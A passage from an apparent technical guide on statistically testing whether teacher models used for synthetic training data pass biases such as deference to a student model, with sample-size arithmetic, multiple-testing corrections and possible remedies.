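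An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before training, the developer chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The teachers count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. (Using 90% gives each of the two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, an error rate of 5%.)

With a margin of 3 points and nine seeds per cell, the interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be between −1.3 and 1.3 for the interval to fit inside the margin. Two teachers that do not differ would pass about 81% of the time. With three seeds, the interval extends 3.2 points each way, so it fits only if the runs happen to vary less than usual.

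The margin should depend on how the model will be used. For example, it could be the smallest change in deference that readers notice when they compare answers. Researchers should set it before seeing the results, because any two teachers count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

Equivalent teachers can still share a bias, so the developer should apply the same test to the shift between the untrained student and the neutral runs. In the invented example, that shift is 5 with a standard error of 0.7, well outside a margin of 3, so the pipeline would not pass as neutral even if the two teachers had matched perfectly.

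### Testing many values at once

A developer who does not know which values to worry about will measure many. Suppose two teachers do not differ on any of 40 values. At the usual 5% threshold, on average two of the 40 comparisons will look significant. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 values, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00125, and with nine seeds a difference must exceed about 3.5 points instead of 2. The invented difference of 6 would still pass, but the test would usually miss a real difference of 3.

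The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more findings by limiting the expected share of false ones among them. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/40. Suppose the four smallest are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.0035 and 0.02. Their limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the first three count as findings, whereas Bonferroni's method accepts only the first. The method suits a first search, which the developer can follow with new seeds and a short list of values.

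A developer who claims that the teachers are equivalent on all 40 values needs no correction for multiple tests, because every value has to pass its own test. But if truly identical teachers pass each test 81% of the time, they pass 40 independent tests only about once in 5,000 attempts. With 25 seeds per cell, that chance rises to about 97%. Showing that a teacher is neutral on many values therefore takes many more seeds than finding one bias.

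A permutation test can compare whole profiles of values without testing each value separately. The developer measures how far apart the two teachers' groups of students are across all 40 values, then reassigns the students to the teachers in every possible way and counts how often the groups are at least as far apart. With three students per teacher there are 20 possible assignments, and swapping the two groups gives the same distance, so the *p*-value can't fall below 10%. With nine students per teacher there are 48,620 assignments, which lowers that limit to about 0.004%.

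### Choosing the teachers

GLM 4.5 Air and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two teachers in *Persona Cartography*, may have similar biases. A better pair would come from different developers and, as far as published training summaries show, would not have been trained on synthetic data from the same model. The developer should also score several candidate teachers on the values of interest and choose two that differ.

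Ideally, one teacher scores above the untrained student and the other below it. Suppose that without any constitution, teacher A scores 66 for deference, the student 50 and teacher B 42. In the invented example, the student trained on B's data under the neutral constitution still rose to 52. We would expect B's ordinary manner to lower the score, so the most likely explanations are the procedure and the way B interprets the neutral constitution.

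Scoring B with that constitution in its prompt would help to choose between the two explanations. If B still scored 42, the procedure would be the more likely cause. If B scored 60, it would apparently be interpreting "neutral" as deferential.

The prompted teacher's score cannot replace training, however. In Dhoot and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, the models made the suitably cautious choice at these rates, with the best constitution for each:

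| Model | Untrained (%) | Prompted teacher (%) | Trained student (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 85 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 86 | 39 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 87 | 86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 88 | 91 |

The four prompted teachers were almost equally cautious, but their students ranged from 39% to 91%.

A teacher's score can also be a poor guide to its student's ability. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the CL-bench benchmark, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of any student. The best student scored 22.8, and its teacher was a mid-ranked Qwen model that scored 23.9.

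The results could also depend on whether each teacher belongs to the student's model family. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a study of synthetic data in many languages, recommends a teacher from the student's own family because such teachers passed on abilities better. If teacher A belonged to the student's family and teacher B did not, A might have a larger effect just because the student learns more readily from it. Both teachers should come from outside the family, or the experiment should include at least two from inside it and at least two from outside.

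Comparing two teachers also supports a conclusion about only those two. A developer who wants to know how much the choice of teacher matters in general would learn more from six teachers with three seeds each than from two teachers with nine seeds each, though the estimate for any particular pair would be less precise.

### What to do about a bias

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants the humorous persona without the teacher's deference. If the effects simply add up, the options would give these scores:

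| Option | Expected deference |
| --- | --- |
| Keep teacher A | 70 |
| Mix the two teachers' data equally | 67 |
| Switch to teacher B | 64 |
| Subtract the teacher's own neutral adapter | 62 |

The remaining 12 points above the untrained model come with the humorous constitution, so removing them means rewriting it.

**Mixing teachers** halves the difference between their biases but leaves any bias they share. In this example, it is worse than switching to B. Mixing is more useful when the developer cares about many values, because B may be the more biased teacher on some of them, and a mixture avoids the full bias of the worse teacher on each value.

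The evidence comes from safety training and is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained students on responses that a reward model picked from a pool of six or eleven models. These students resisted jailbreaks better than students whose chosen responses all came from one stronger model, but worse than students trained entirely on their own responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 10-point gap between the six-model pool and the student's own responses is only 1.7 standard errors, because the test had 100 requests. The same order held across three model families, which is stronger evidence.

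Diluting biased data with unrelated data seems less promising. When Liu and colleagues added general task data to their unbalanced opinion data, the trained models still exaggerated the imbalance.

**Having one model write both sides of each pair** has better support. Under the DPO formula, habits common to both responses should cancel, and Baines's team got cleaner traits this way. Wang's team tried three sources for the chosen responses (GPT-4o, larger open models and answers people picked) and paired each with the student's own rejected responses. These three pairings gave the worst safety results. Since the sources were different, the pairing itself is a likely cause.

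This remedy can't remove a teacher's own idea of the trait, however, and it did not make the control adapter in *Persona Cartography* neutral.

**Subtracting a control adapter** should remove both the teacher's general habits and the procedure effect, if adapters add up as the table assumes. Subtraction worked in Lowet and Kurzeja's jailbreak experiment, but when Baines's team tried to correct its adapters with a direction they all shared, the adapters lost the intended traits. A control adapter trained on the same teacher's data is a more specific correction than that direction, but nobody has tested whether subtracting one removes a persona's side effects.

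Subtraction also adds noise. If the scores of single adapters have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two independent ones has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2. Averaging nine neutral adapters before subtracting reduces this to about 3.2. Starting the neutral and humorous adapters from the same random numbers might reduce it further.

Letting the student teach itself removes the outside teacher, but Dhoot and colleagues' results suggest that some students would learn the persona poorly. Tang and Yen found that having another model rewrite the teacher's answers can replace one bias with another.

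Whichever remedy the developer chooses, checking only the value that prompted it could be misleading. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, students of two teachers scored 19.8 and 22.8 on CL-bench after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised their scores to 24.5 and 24.6, but a gap remained on a related benchmark, CL-bench Life, where they scored 9.1 and 13.8.

The final check also needs new seeds. If four remedies work equally well and the developer tests each with nine runs, the remedy with the best average will look about one point better than it really is, just by chance.
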